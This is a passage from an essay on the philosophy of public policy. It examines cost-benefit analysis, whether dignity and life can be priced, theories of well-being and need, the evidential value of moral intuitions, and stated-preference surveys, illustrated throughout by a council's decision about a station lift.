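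Calculations can also rest on unstated judgements. In a memo in the early 1990s, Larry Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank, called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable", because illness there costs less in lost earnings. Bueno de Mesquita grants that moving the waste might raise total well-being, and that the calculation forces opponents to take the argument seriously. But the memo's conclusion also depends on the premise that a policy is good if it maximises total material gains. This premise is ethical, and it rules out objections about responsibility or fairness before the calculation starts.

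In another of Bueno de Mesquita's stories, a researcher had found that moving children from abusive homes into foster care did them enough good to justify the cost. A critic objected that the study left out what the parents would pay to keep the children at home. The researcher conceded the point and did not reply that children have a right not to suffer abuse. Bueno de Mesquita thinks that analysts slip into this way of thinking because material gains and losses are easy to count, and says: "We are utilitarians because we quantify." (Utilitarians judge policies by the total well-being they produce.)

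Numbers can mislead even when nobody disputes the arithmetic. Heinzerling and Ackerman discuss a widely cited table of what different regulations cost per year of life saved, which politicians used as evidence of government waste. The table put the cost of one control on pulp mill pollution at $99 billion per year of life saved. The government had never proposed that control, or any of the other controls on paper and pulp mills that Heinzerling and Ackerman list from the table.

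Yet critics can test a published figure in ways that they can't test a description such as "grave". Farber considers an analysis of rules against prison rape that valued preventing one rape at $310,000 or $480,000. Those values imply that someone would accept a one in 100 chance of rape each year for about $4,000 in extra pay, which Farber sees no reason to believe. If the officials had written only that rape is a grave harm, nobody could have caught the mistake. This argument for numbers is an argument for stating judgements openly, which officials can also partly do in words, by describing what they compared and which facts would change their minds.

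### Does every choice imply a price?

In his review, Sunstein also argues that people who refuse to put a price on life still do so implicitly. No regulator would remove all carbon monoxide from the air, since that would mean giving up petrol engines. Every regulator therefore decides at some point that further reductions would cost too much, and Sunstein asks why they should not be honest about it.

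The economist Jonathan Aldred examines the inference behind this claim. In an example from Aldred (2002), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Incommensurability and Rough Equality*, a government approves a project that will bring economic benefits of £2.5 million and cost five lives. It has apparently valued each life at less than £500,000. The division is correct, but the result is only an upper limit, and it describes one decision. To use it as a price, an analyst must assume that:

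- the government weighed nothing except the money and the lives;
- the decision was right, or at least had public support;
- the same rate applies to other decisions about life.

Aldred calls the implied value of a past decision "both pointless and harmless", because the decision is already over. Problems arise when an analyst applies that value to the next decision.

Someone who believes that values are plural, as *Value in Ethics and Economics* (Anderson 1993) argues, can therefore reply that a choice shows at most a ranking in one case, whereas a rate of exchange would have to hold in other cases too. On Raz's view the choice may not show even that, because people can choose between options that have no ranking. Suppose there is no definite answer to whether the dignity of a station's passengers is worth more than a given sum between £20,000 and £90,000. The council might build a lift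 at one station despite a shortfall of £43,000 and refuse one at a similar station where the shortfall is £35,000. The first decision seems to value dignity at more than £43,000 and the second at less than £35,000, but each was permissible on its own.

The passengers at the second station would still be entitled to an explanation. Aldred quotes an example of unequal treatment from the economist Jones-Lee. British decisions implied a value of less than £1,000 per life when the government declined to require child-proof medicine containers, and more than £20 million when it set safety standards for high-rise flats. Aldred replies that the two cases differed in other ways. Disabled people struggle with child-proof lids and millions of adults find them a nuisance, and the lower figure probably left this out. That may explain part of the gap, but the higher figure is more than 20,000 times the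 lower one. Implied prices are useful here because they give officials a reason to look for an unjustified difference, even if no single correct price exists.

### Going round in a circle and losing each time

Each of the council's yearly swaps between the lift and the meadow was permissible, but together they left the town with a worse version of what it started with. The council can move its money from a lift with a bench to the meadow, and later from the meadow to the lift alone, and the town has lost the bench. If the council then pays £2,000 to restore the bench and starts again, ten rounds cost it £20,000 and leave the town where it began. Philosophers call this a money pump. It cannot happen to a government that can rank all its options and swaps only for something at least as good. If the lift alone were at least as good as the meadow, and the meadow at least as good as the lift with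 a bench, the lift alone would have to be at least as good as the lift with a bench, which it isn't. Critics of incomparability conclude that a state needs a complete ranking, and pricing everything would supply one.

The argument relies on three principles that cannot all be true if some options are incomparable:

- when neither of two options is better, a government may choose either;
- what it may choose depends only on the options now in front of it;
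- it should not knowingly make a series of choices that ends in something worse than it could have had.

The critics give up incomparability and keep all three principles. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, supports the first principle by arguing that a choice between incomparable options can be justified in a way that even people who think justification depends on comparison could accept.

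Another way out is to reject the second principle, as Broome and Chang in effect do by appealing to past choices. The council could refuse any option worse than one it has given up. However, two towns with the same meadow and the same offer might then face different rules because of their histories. This is less strange for a government than for a private person, since officials keep records and have to explain reversals. But Aldred sees no reason why governments should feel bound by their predecessors' decisions, and a majority elected to reverse a policy would probably agree.

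One could also reject the third principle and accept that a series of reasonable steps can end badly. That is easy to accept when the loss is a bench, but much harder when the loss is large and officials can foresee it.

None of these replies is a reason to ignore the meadow. A government that ranked every option by cost alone would have a complete ranking, and its choices would never go in a circle. But it would also reject every lift and every park that cost more than doing nothing. A government can be consistent and still be wrong, but consistency is worth having, so the sequence argument is a reason to keep track of past choices and explain changes of mind.

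### The moral objection to pricing

Some critics would reject a price for dignity or life even if economists could find one. Heinzerling and Ackerman object that nobody can buy the right to kill someone for $6.3 million, a value of a statistical life that officials used at the time. Defenders answer that the figure prices small risks rather than lives. Heinzerling and Ackerman reply that if a life has infinite value, a millionth of that value is also infinite.

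That reply assumes that a loss is infinite if no sum of money would make up for it, but Aldred shows that such a loss can be finite. Suppose, using a formula like Aldred's, that a person's well-being is 100 − 1,000 ÷ (10 + Y), where Y is income in thousands of pounds. At £40,000 a year, well-being is 80. More money always helps, but it can never add more than 20 points. No sum would then compensate for a loss of 25 points, although the loss is finite and a new hospital worth 30 points would outweigh it. A one in a million risk of the same loss lowers well-being by only 0.000025 points on average, which about 6p would offset. So the person could accept pence for the tiny risk and still refuse any sum for the certain loss. Broome makes a similar point about measuring losses in roses. No number of roses would compensate for a serious loss, but that does not make the loss infinite.

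Another objection is that prices record the wrong attitude. The philosopher Mark Sagoff found that his students opposed a ski resort in a nearby wilderness but would ski there if someone built it. Heinzerling and Ackerman see no contradiction, because the students wanted to keep the wilderness as citizens and to ski as consumers. An analyst who counted only their spending would record a demand for the resort. Amartya Sen adds that people cannot sensibly say what they would pay to clean up an oil spill without knowing what others will pay, since one person's money cannot clean it up.

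Posner and Sunstein answer that people's moral commitments affect their own well-being. They imagine John, who suffers when dolphins suffer. They argue that the amount John is willing to pay to protect dolphins is the best available measure of his loss, and that ignoring it would make protection too weak. American regulators reasoned similarly when they assessed a rule on access to buildings. They noted that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs if the average American without a disability would pay a very small amount for wheelchair users' access.

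The answer works for John's distress, but it doesn't measure the wrong done to the dolphins. Posner and Sunstein accept this and say the law's main purpose is to protect the dolphins. They would even exclude money offered by someone who supports dolphins on principle but would feel no loss if the dolphins died. They also exclude commitments that conflict with the constitution or a statute, such as a belief in racial segregation, however much people would pay to promote them. So officials must decide whose moral commitments count before they add up any offers, and they cannot use willingness to pay to decide this.

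The legal scholar Rachel Bayefsky objects to pricing dignity. Her paper *Dignity as a value in agency cost-benefit analysis* considers a rule on accessible toilets. Analysts calculated that the rule would be worth its cost if users valued safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under five cents a visit. Even if users would pay more, nobody could tell how much of the money was for dignity. Bayefsky's deeper objection is that any price gives dignity the wrong kind of value. Refusing to price certain goods is part of valuing them properly, as in Raz's example of the indignant spouse.

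Arden Rowell, another legal scholar, replies that people spend money to protect even goods they consider incommensurable with money. Willingness to pay can therefore measure part of a good's value, Rowell argues, and refusing to monetise the good treats people as if they would pay nothing for it. Bayefsky answers that someone can be willing to spend money on a good but unwilling to think of it in terms of money. This seems right, and it limits the argument from omission, because an agency that does not price dignity values it at zero only if it also leaves dignity out of the decision.

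Critics also fear that official prices will lead people to treat such goods as things for sale. According to Huang, Matthew Adler concluded that incommensurability does not rule out cost-benefit analysis, and allowed only this psychological claim as a possible exception. Aldred notes that few studies examine the harm in detail and that economists dispute the best-known one, Richard Titmuss's study of blood donation. The fear is reasonable, but there is little evidence that government appraisals change how people value things.

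### Weighing without a price

Critics of pricing generally accept that governments should consider costs. In their law-review article *Pricing the priceless*, Ackerman and Heinzerling object to reducing advantages and disadvantages to dollars, and note that most ways of setting environmental standards already take some account of both. In *The Discipline of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sen distinguishes the method's basic principles, which are fairly uncontroversial, from additional requirements that cause more disagreement. A government can keep the principles without requiring a price for every effect.

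To decide on the lift, the council needs to compare two outcomes. In one, the town gets the lift, which saves time and lets passengers reach their trains unaided. In the other, it keeps the swifts' nests and whatever else it would do with the money. The council could include the nests by listing environmental losses in physical terms beside the accounts, a method Lenman mentions. If the councillors judge the first outcome better, they have weighed dignity against £43,000 without assigning dignity a monetary value.

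A sceptic may say that they have still priced it, at £43,000 or more. Bayefsky thinks the difference matters most when dignity is outweighed. Someone who buys a commodity owes nothing beyond its price. But if the council decides that it can't afford the lift, the passengers lose something that the money saved does not replace, which Bayefsky calls a "moral remainder". Staff will still carry them up the stairs, whatever the council calls their loss, so the remainder means something to them only if the council acts on it, for example by looking for a cheaper ramp or reconsidering the lift when building costs fall.

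## What can show that an outcome is good, beyond our considering it good?

A councillor who thinks the passengers' dignity is worth the lift's £43,000 shortfall has no figure to support that judgement. A colleague may tell her that she has only stated a preference. If he is right, the council has nothing to discuss, and a vote will decide between her preference and his.

People usually talk about policy as if an outcome can be good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of it. A retired official might say that his department once thought it good to send disabled children to distant institutions, and that the department was wrong. He means that the approval was a mistake, not just that his own attitude has changed, so there must be some standard that the approval failed to meet. It is hard to say what that standard could be when the values involved cannot be measured.

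### Measured outcomes need a judgement too

Anyone with a stopwatch can check that the lift would save 8,000 hours a year, but timing can't show that saving them is good, or as good as whatever else £80,000 would buy. Somebody had to judge that the time is worth having and that willingness to pay is a fair guide to how much it is worth.

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova (2016), in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?*, calls findings that depend on such judgements "mixed claims". A mixed claim is a hypothesis about causes or correlations in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes lower well-being" is an example, because researchers must decide what well-being is before they can measure it. Some psychologists define it as a balance of positive over negative emotions, others as satisfaction with one's life as a whole, and others as functioning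 well, with competence, relationships and a sense of meaning.

The choice of definition can change the result. Alexandrova cites a 2010 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which found that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being. (In 2023 Kahneman and two other colleagues revised this, finding that happiness keeps rising with income for most people.) Even with an agreed definition, officials must show that a particular measure fits it, as Hersch (2016) points out in *Measuring Well-Being for Public Policy; Doing without Theory*. Those who equate well-being with satisfied preferences, for instance, could use national income or household consumption.

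The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought scientists could leave value judgements to others. They would report only conditional findings, such as "if well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes lower it". Alexandrova replies that there are too many possible definitions to study them all, so researchers must judge which are plausible. She also thinks researchers learn about value from the facts they study. Psychologists who have seen what growing up in an orphanage does to children have better reason than most people to count attachment as part of a child's well-being.

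Putting a number on an outcome does not settle whether it is good, and can make that question harder to see. Alexandrova reports that a British Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost–benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

### Moore's open question

The economist's remark treats a value judgement as a matter of definition. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore attacked all such definitions with what philosophers now call the open-question argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) gives two versions. Suppose "good" meant "pleasant". First, "pleasure is good" would mean only "pleasure is pleasure", yet people who say it are making a claim that others could dispute. Second, "this is pleasant but not good" would contradict itself, as "he is a married bachelor" does. It doesn't, so we can know that something is pleasant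 and still ask whether it is good.

The same test works on the economist's definition. A minister who asks whether the option with the highest net benefit is really the best one has not misunderstood any words. The test also works on approval. Councillors can sensibly ask themselves, "We approve of the lift, but is it good?", so "good" does not mean "approved of by us". In 1912 Moore added that if people who made value judgements were only reporting their attitudes, they could never disagree. If one councillor reports that she approves of the lift and another reports that he disapproves of it, both reports can be true.

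Critics reply that Moore's test covers only one definition at a time, so an untested definition might still pass. They add that the test may be circular, since someone who defines good as pleasure will insist that "pleasure is good" is true by definition, however informative it sounds. They also argue that correct definitions can be informative, because people may use a concept for years without seeing everything it contains. Moore's defenders answer that a definition normally stops seeming informative once someone accepts it, whereas a person who becomes convinced that only pleasure is good can still see how others might dispute it.

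The most influential objection compares goodness with water. Water is H2O, even though the word "water" does not mean "H2O" and chemists had to discover what water is. Goodness might likewise be some natural property, such as the satisfaction of desires, even if the word means something else. Defenders reply with a thought experiment, adapted here to two isolated towns. Suppose health explains how people use the word "good" in one town and wealth explains it in the other. If "good" worked like "water", it would refer to health in the first town and to wealth in the second. A visitor from one town who called a policy good would then not be contradicting locals in the other who called it bad, yet it seems obvious that they would be disagreeing.

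Philosophers have reached no consensus on Moore's argument. According to *Open question argument* (McPherson, 2015), its most influential defenders now stress the practical role of ethical concepts in deliberation, which is hard to explain if "good" just names a natural property. For policy, it is enough to draw the modest conclusion that nobody can show an outcome is good by defining "good" as "having the highest net benefit", or dismiss the councillor by defining it as "what I like". But the argument does not prove that there is any fact for the councillor to be right about.

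### What the councillor might be claiming

A realist holds that there is such a fact. On this view the lift is good or not whatever anyone thinks, so every councillor and passenger could be mistaken about it. That explains the retired official's remark well, but the realist still has to explain how anyone finds out whether the lift is good. Moore answered that we recognise basic truths about value without inferring them from anything else, though he accepted that we can get them wrong.

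Expressivists hold that the councillor is expressing an attitude, much as someone does who says "let's build it", and is not describing anything. Expressing an attitude differs from reporting one. "Let's build it" and "let's not" conflict, although neither is true or false, so expressivists can explain disagreement in a way that the view Moore attacked could not. Late in life, Moore conceded that C. L. Stevenson's version of expressivism had as good a claim to be true as his own view, but he later withdrew the concession. Expressivists can still criticise an attitude for resting on a false belief about what happens at the station, or for clashing with the councillor's other attitudes. Later expressivists such as Simon Blackburn add that people can disapprove now of what they would do if their attitudes changed. On this account, the official's remark expresses his present disapproval of what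 he once approved.

For a constructivist, a value judgement is correct if it would result from a suitable procedure, such as a deliberation in which everyone affected is informed and has an equal say. A councillor who calls an outcome good is then predicting the conclusion of a discussion that may never take place. Constructivists have to say what makes a procedure suitable without relying on the judgements it is supposed to produce. If they require equal respect for the participants, for example, they have already assumed that equal respect is good.

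J. L. Mackie argued that our value judgements are all false, because we mean them to describe objective facts about value and there are no such facts. A council that accepted this would still have to decide about the lift, and would probably go on asking which decision it could defend.

The council does not have to settle this dispute. On the first three views, the councillor can be mistaken even if she feels strongly. A realist, an expressivist and a constructivist could all tell her to check her facts, compare the case with others and listen to the passengers, though they would disagree about why this helps.

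### Satisfied desires

The council could judge an outcome by whether people get what they want. Economists favour this standard partly because it seems modest, since it lets people speak for themselves instead of requiring economists to say what is good for them. By this standard, the lift is good for wheelchair users because they want to reach the platform unaided.

Desires can be misinformed, as when someone wants to eat a food without knowing that they are allergic to it. The usual solution is to count only what people would want if they knew the relevant facts. But officials can't simply observe these informed desires. They have to infer them, and their own values can influence the result.

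Desires can also adapt to bad conditions. A wheelchair user who found it humiliating to have staff carry her onto trains may have switched to the bus and, over time, lost all interest in the railway. If the council counts only desires, it will miss her loss because she no longer wants to take the train. Kwarciński (2019), in *On the Importance of the Philosophy of Well-being*, calls such adaptive preferences one of the most important challenges to the theory.

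Officials can also misuse this diagnosis. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that people are too quick to treat disabled people's contentment as adaptation when it may reflect a reasonable view of a good life. A preference can change to suit someone's circumstances without being defective, as when people learn to like their jobs and their neighbours. An official who calls such a preference defective needs some reason, independent of the preference itself, to think that the circumstances were bad.

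Some desires also have little to do with the life of the person who has them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubted that anyone could have a duty to improve a person's well-being by changing the colour of Uranus in the year 20,000, even if that person wanted it changed. A resident's wish to protect swifts she will never see raises a similar but weaker doubt. Their nests may well matter, but not necessarily because losing them would make her life worse.

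### Needs

Needs seem to offer firmer evidence that an outcome is good, because a person can need something, such as an operation, without wanting it. The philosopher David Wiggins distinguished needing something for a purpose, as one needs a knife to cut bread, from needing it absolutely. Roughly, a person needs something absolutely if they will suffer harm without it under any arrangement that is realistically possible and morally acceptable. The passengers do not need the lift by this test, because a ramp would also work, but they may need a way to travel that does not humiliate them.

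The test depends on what counts as harm, which is itself a value judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* lists doubts about the objectivity of needs among the main reasons for scepticism. Doyal, in *Thinking about Human Need*, responds that people who reject universal standards still rely on them. If they think pluralism is better than dictatorship, this is presumably because people flourish under it, and they cannot explain "flourish" without some universal account of what people need. This argument works against critics who make such comparisons, but it does not show which account of needs is right.

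Doyal and Gough, in their book on human need, tried to give a standard for good outcomes that doesn't depend on our considering them good. They treated health and autonomy as basic needs, compared countries using welfare statistics, and judged how well other countries met needs against the level of provision in Sweden, which performed best on average. Soper, in *A Theory of Human Need*, thinks that any attempt to make a theory of needs this precise runs into problems. For example, a country's success in raising life expectancy does not show that its citizens are autonomous.

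The economist A. J. Culyer, in *Need, greed and Mark Twain's cat*, argues that in social policy people need things only as means to an end. He concludes that officials should always ask what something is needed for, and that nobody can need a means that does not work. In his view, the ends are things that people desire, perhaps for moral reasons, and governments can trade them off against each other. He objects to theories that treat needs as absolute, because they make it hard to say what a poor country should do when it cannot meet them all. Asking what something is needed for is a useful check on campaigners who say "we need a lift", but someone still has to show that the end the lift serves is good.

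On Culyer's account, needs are as replaceable as any other means. Fardell defends the opposite view for a class of "personal needs", which arise from a person's deepest commitments. Fardell says that something is a need in this strong sense if it meets three conditions:

- satisfying it matters for its own sake;
- it exists whether or not the person is aware of it;
- the person cannot get rid of it just by deciding to.

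One objection is that people choose their commitments. A painter needs canvas, but she may not need to be a painter. Fardell grants that many people take up careers and later drop them, but denies that these are commitments in the relevant sense, since a real commitment binds a person whether or not they would now choose it.

Personal needs differ from the minimal, universal needs that most theorists have in mind. Suppose a reservoir will flood a valley that a farmer's family has worked for generations. A government that rehouses and feeds the farmer has met every universal need, but if farming that valley is one of the farmer's commitments, a personal need remains unmet. On Fardell's theory even satisfying another personal need would not make up for it. That is a reason to judge the outcome worse than a compensation scheme would imply. It does not show that the government must save the valley,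 since Fardell denies that other people always have a duty to satisfy such needs. (Whether any needs should come before other goods is a separate question.)

### Objective lists and capabilities

Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. The wheelchair user who no longer cares about trains has still lost something if mobility is on the list.

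The best-known version in public policy comes from Amartya Sen, who proposed judging how people's lives go by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. Kwarciński gives the example that owning a car is different from driving it, and both are different from being able to drive when one wants to, which also depends on health, income and surroundings. A town may likewise have trains that a wheelchair user cannot use without help. Since a capability is an opportunity, the council can provide the ability to travel without telling anyone to use it.

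Sen thinks that no single list of capabilities would suit every purpose, and that people should decide through public discussion which ones matter for each purpose. Martha Nussbaum offers a list of ten, which includes bodily health, affiliation, play, relations with other species and control over one's political and material environment. Such a list helps officials notice what they have left out. The lift bears on affiliation, and the swifts on relations with other species. But the list gives no way to weigh one against the other, and someone had to decide what went on it. Nussbaum herself warns against "Platonism", her name for the view that what people want is basically irrelevant because their desires are so unreliable.

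### Following people's own idea of a good life

Two other philosophers, Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius, think that governments should not choose among these theories. Under their "pragmatic subjectivism", published in 2015, a policy meant to improve people's lives should promote what those people regard as good for them. That means pleasure for someone who thinks pleasure is the only good, and excellence for an Aristotelian. The proposal is neutral on whether these people are right. It relies on respect for persons and the idea that a policy must be justifiable to the people it is meant to benefit. They think that, to avoid adaptive and passing preferences, officials should look to people's values, which are more stable, and only to the values that concern those people's own well-being.

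Kwarciński objects that this is less neutral than it sounds, because a government that refuses to promote any idea of the good life is promoting a liberal one. Citizens who believe in a common good will reasonably feel that it has taken sides. Kwarciński also doubts that officials can find out what people value. Haybron and Tiberius concede that there is often no definitive account of what a person truly values, and questionnaires record only what people say they value.

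Haybron and Tiberius propose pragmatic subjectivism, under which officials follow people's own values without relying on a standard of what is good for people. In *No Theory-Free Lunches in Well-Being Policy*, the philosopher Gil Hersch presents a dilemma for this proposal. If officials follow people's values only where every major theory of well-being agrees, such as on health and freedom from suffering, they do not need pragmatic subjectivism, because any of the theories would lead to the same policy. If they go further, people's values may be wrong, as when someone refuses medical treatment that they need. Haybron and Tiberius say that such values tend not to be radically mistaken, but nobody can know this without the kind of standard their proposal was supposed to avoid.

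Hersch's argument is a serious problem for anyone who treats people's values as evidence of what is good for them. It is less damaging if the proposal rests on respect for those people. A council can have a duty to ask wheelchair users what they want from their own station, and to give their answer great weight, even if they might be mistaken. But the council has then shown that it treated them properly, not that the outcome is good.

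Hersch prefers a compromise that combines the central commitment of each family of theories. For policy purposes, something would count towards a person's well-being only if the person experiences it, endorses it and is not deceived about it. Reaching the platform unaided easily meets these conditions. Saving the nests would not count towards the well-being of a resident who cares about swifts but never learns what happened to them. Hersch accepts results like this. A researcher whose work leads to a cure would likewise gain no well-being from the cure without learning of it. The account covers only well-being, so the council would need some other way to consider fairness or the swifts themselves.

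In practice the theories conflict less often than this debate suggests. Hersch, in *The Narrowed Domain of Disagreement for Well-Being Policy*, notes that they might give different answers on whether it is good for someone to agonise over a spouse's birthday present, but no liberal government has a policy on that. Governments also deal with populations, where many individual differences stop mattering. Alexandrova advises researchers to check whether a finding holds on every major conception of well-being before arguing about which is correct. The benefit to the lift's users seems to pass this test, because they want it, it serves a plausible need, and it expands what they can do. The value of a landscape is harder to establish this way. In one of Hersch's examples, a national park looks like a waste of money if most people have no wish to go outdoors, but may be a good investment on an objective-list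 theory. In such a case the council has to rely on a judgement that conflicts with some of the theories.

### When is an intuition evidence?

The councillor may say that she can just see that it is wrong to leave passengers dependent on being carried. Philosophers call such a judgement, which is not inferred from other judgements, an intuition. All the standards above depend partly on intuitions, because people reject a theory when it gives an answer that seems clearly wrong. It would therefore be odd to accept the theories and ignore intuitions altogether.

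An intuition is evidence only to the extent that a person would be less likely to have it if it were false. Suppose a councillor approves of 80% of the schemes that are good and 40% of those that are not. If the odds that a scheme is good start out even, her approval raises them to two to one (80:40). Another councillor approves of 95% of both kinds because he favours any scheme in his own ward. His approval does not change the odds, however sincere he is. Ten councillors who have all read the same campaign leaflet also do not provide ten separate pieces of evidence.

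These percentages are invented, and nobody could collect real ones for value judgements, because counting how often a councillor is right would require another way to tell which schemes are good. We can check an intuition about dignity only against other value judgements and against facts, and we have no equivalent of the boiling water used to check a thermometer.

Moore suggested isolating an intuition from distractions by imagining a universe containing only the thing in question and asking whether that universe would be good. This works tolerably well for beauty but badly for dignity at the station, because part of the humiliation is that everyone else walks up the steps. Other philosophers, including A. C. Ewing, thought that a thing's value could depend on its relations to other things, as most values in public policy seem to.

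### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers have developed a method for checking intuitions against one another, which John Rawls named "reflective equilibrium" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). People start with judgements about particular cases that they make calmly and without a personal stake. They then look for principles that would explain these judgements, and where a principle conflicts with a judgement, they revise whichever seems less secure. They stop when the principles and judgements fit together, and resume if a new case or argument disturbs the fit.

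Suppose the council considers three invented proposals, leaving the swifts aside. It has already turned down the third one.

| Proposal | People who benefit | Net cost | Cost per person | First judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift at the main station | 30 | £43,000 | about £1,400 | Build |
| Lift at a rural halt | 1 | £900,000 | £900,000 | Refuse |
| Accessible changing room at the pool, where disabled swimmers now change behind a screen in a corridor | 40 | £30,000 | £750 | Refuse |

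A councillor begins with the principle that the town should end any indignity in its public places, whatever the cost. This supports spending on the main station, but it also requires the lift at the halt, which would cost £900,000 and serve one person who could take a taxi. The councillors are surer that the lift at the halt is not worth building than they are of the principle, so they weaken the principle. The new version is that the town should end an indignity when it happens regularly and the cost per person is modest.

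The weaker principle fits both stations, but it also supports the changing room, which would cost less per person than the lift. The councillors look for a difference. Someone suggests that train travel is essential and swimming is leisure, but most journeys from the station are leisure trips. Someone else recalls that no swimmers came to the meeting where the council rejected the changing room, whereas the rail passengers' group has written every month. That explains the different treatment but does not justify it. This time the councillors keep the principle and reopen the decision about the pool.

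Without measuring anyone's dignity, the council has learned that one of its judgements probably depended on who complained. But a group can also fit its judgements together around a shared prejudice. If every councillor thought that disabled people belonged at home, they could reach an equilibrium in which the town built nothing for them. Rawls's restriction to calm and disinterested judgements helps a little, but people can be calm about a prejudice. It helps more to bring in outside facts and to consult people outside the group, whose judgements may not fit with the group's.

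### Framing and moral rules of thumb

Some psychologists think that intuitions are too unstable to be a starting point. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told people that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain option. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% preferred the certain option, although the choices were the same. At least some people must have been responding to the wording rather than the outcome.

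In *Moral Heuristics* (2005), Cass Sunstein extends this criticism to moral judgement. He argues that people often rely on simple moral rules, such as "do not betray a trust", that usually work well but go wrong in unusual cases. In one study he discusses, many people chose an air bag that left them with a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash over one that cut the chance to 1% but added a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill them. They seem to have found death from a safety device so repugnant that they accepted almost twice the risk to avoid it.

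The air-bag case looks like a mistake because the people choosing presumably wanted to survive. Mistakes are harder to identify when the goal itself is in dispute. Sunstein also thinks that people who object to tradable pollution permits may be misapplying a rule against paying to do wrong. An objector could answer that polluting is a wrong, and that a permit makes it look like a purchase. Evidence about how people form judgements does not settle who is mistaken, because that depends on what is wrong with pollution.

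Framing effects therefore give us reason to distrust particular intuitions, and we can test which ones. The council could describe the station to some residents as one where staff help every wheelchair user to the platform, and to others as one where no wheelchair user can reach the platform unaided. Both descriptions are true. If support for the lift falls sharply under the first description, it was probably a reaction to the wording. If support holds under both, framing effects are a much weaker reason to distrust it.

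### Can anyone be an expert judge of value?

Experience improves some intuitions a great deal. Kahneman studied errors of intuition, while the psychologist Gary Klein studied people such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions in seconds without comparing options. The two expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) together, but they agreed on when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough for certain cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through practice and feedback. Nurses in neonatal units can meet these conditions when they sense that a baby has an infection before tests confirm it, but people who pick shares or forecast politics years ahead generally cannot. Kahneman and Klein also warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions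 hold.

Part of the councillor's judgement could meet them. A station worker who has carried passengers for ten years may be able to tell who is embarrassed, and can find out by asking. An access officer may learn which designs disabled people actually use.

If the council wrongly decides that dignity is worth £43,000, the lift still opens, people use it, and the town looks much as it would if the decision had been right. Decisions like this are also rare, and each one differs from the last. The council does get some feedback, because passengers complain or stop complaining, and a town may come to be ashamed of something it once defended. Alexandrova describes philosophers in the tradition of John Dewey who think that values gain objectivity by surviving public criticism and "experiments in living". But complaints and shame show that the town was wrong only if they are themselves justified,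 so they are much weaker feedback than a blood test.

People's intuitions about value therefore deserve more trust when they concern familiar ways one person treats another than when they concern an unfamiliar policy that affects millions. Everyone has long practice with the familiar cases, and the other person can respond. A long career is not by itself a reason to defer to a minister's sense of what dignity is worth.

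### Tests that an unmeasured judgement can fail

The council can still test the councillor's judgement, for example by asking her to state her reasons before the facts come in. Suppose she writes that she will support the lift if staff regularly carry at least 20 people and most of them mind. If the count is three and she supports the lift anyway, she is not doing so for the reason she stated. She may have a better reason, but she should have to give it. Alexandrova similarly asks scientists to say which conception of well-being they assume in a study and to acknowledge the alternatives.

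Her judgement should also be consistent across similar cases, and the council's was not in the case of the pool. Hersch cites the philosopher Jonathan Wolff's observation that inconsistency matters less in policy than in philosophy, because different people make policies at different times as compromises between interests. So an inconsistency does not prove the councillor's judgement wrong, but she ought to be able to point to a relevant difference between the cases or admit that one of the decisions was wrong.

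Another test is whether the judgement holds up given better information. The councillor may have assumed that wheelchair users most dislike being carried. If she talks to them, she may learn that they mind more about having to book help a day ahead, which a staffing change could fix for much less than a lift would cost. She would still think dignity matters, but she might stop supporting the lift. If nothing she could learn would change her mind about the lift, her stated concern for the passengers is probably not why she supports it.

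The last test is whether the people who lose from the decision could accept it. The passengers gain from the lift, so their support for it is not enough. If the £43,000 comes from the budget for an evening bus, the council should explain its reasons to the people who use that bus. They do not all have to agree, since requiring that would give each of them a veto. But if the bus users would lose their only way home from work, they may have a stronger complaint than the passengers, and the council should reconsider.

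Governments can organise this kind of scrutiny. Between 2010 and 2012 Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public whether its proposed measures gave a complete picture of national well-being and balanced subjective and objective indicators properly. The final set included life satisfaction and a sense of meaning as well as life expectancy and education. Alexandrova would go further by bringing together researchers, officials and a representative sample of those affected to debate the options, though she admits such exercises are expensive and may not work.

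Acceptance can mislead in the same way as desire. Bus passengers who have learned to expect little from the council may give up their service without protest, while wealthier residents fight the loss of a few parking spaces. Before it treats their silence as consent, the council has to ask what people were told and what they could realistically have refused. The swifts cannot be asked, so somebody else has to speak for them.

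## What can people's stated preferences tell a government?

The council could ask residents what they would pay to keep the swifts' nests, or whether they would rather have the nests or the lift. Governments rely on such stated preferences most for goods that people care about but don't buy, visit or use.

A resident may value having swifts nest in the town without doing anything an analyst could observe, such as paying to see them. Economists call this passive use value, and it can be far larger than the benefits that show up in behaviour. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, one study put the direct loss from cancelled recreation at about $4 million. A survey for the state of Alaska found that Americans would pay about $3 billion to avoid another such spill. The economist Richard Carson, who helped produce the larger figure, compares the two in *Contingent Valuation*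 (2012). Studies of behaviour missed almost the entire loss if the survey answers are accurate, but the survey may instead have greatly overstated it.

### How a contingent valuation survey works

Contingent valuation is the standard way to get a price from a survey. Researchers describe a change a government could make and ask people whether they would pay for it. The largest recent example followed the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Richard Bishop, Carson and 18 colleagues reported it in *Putting a value on injuries to natural assets* (2017).

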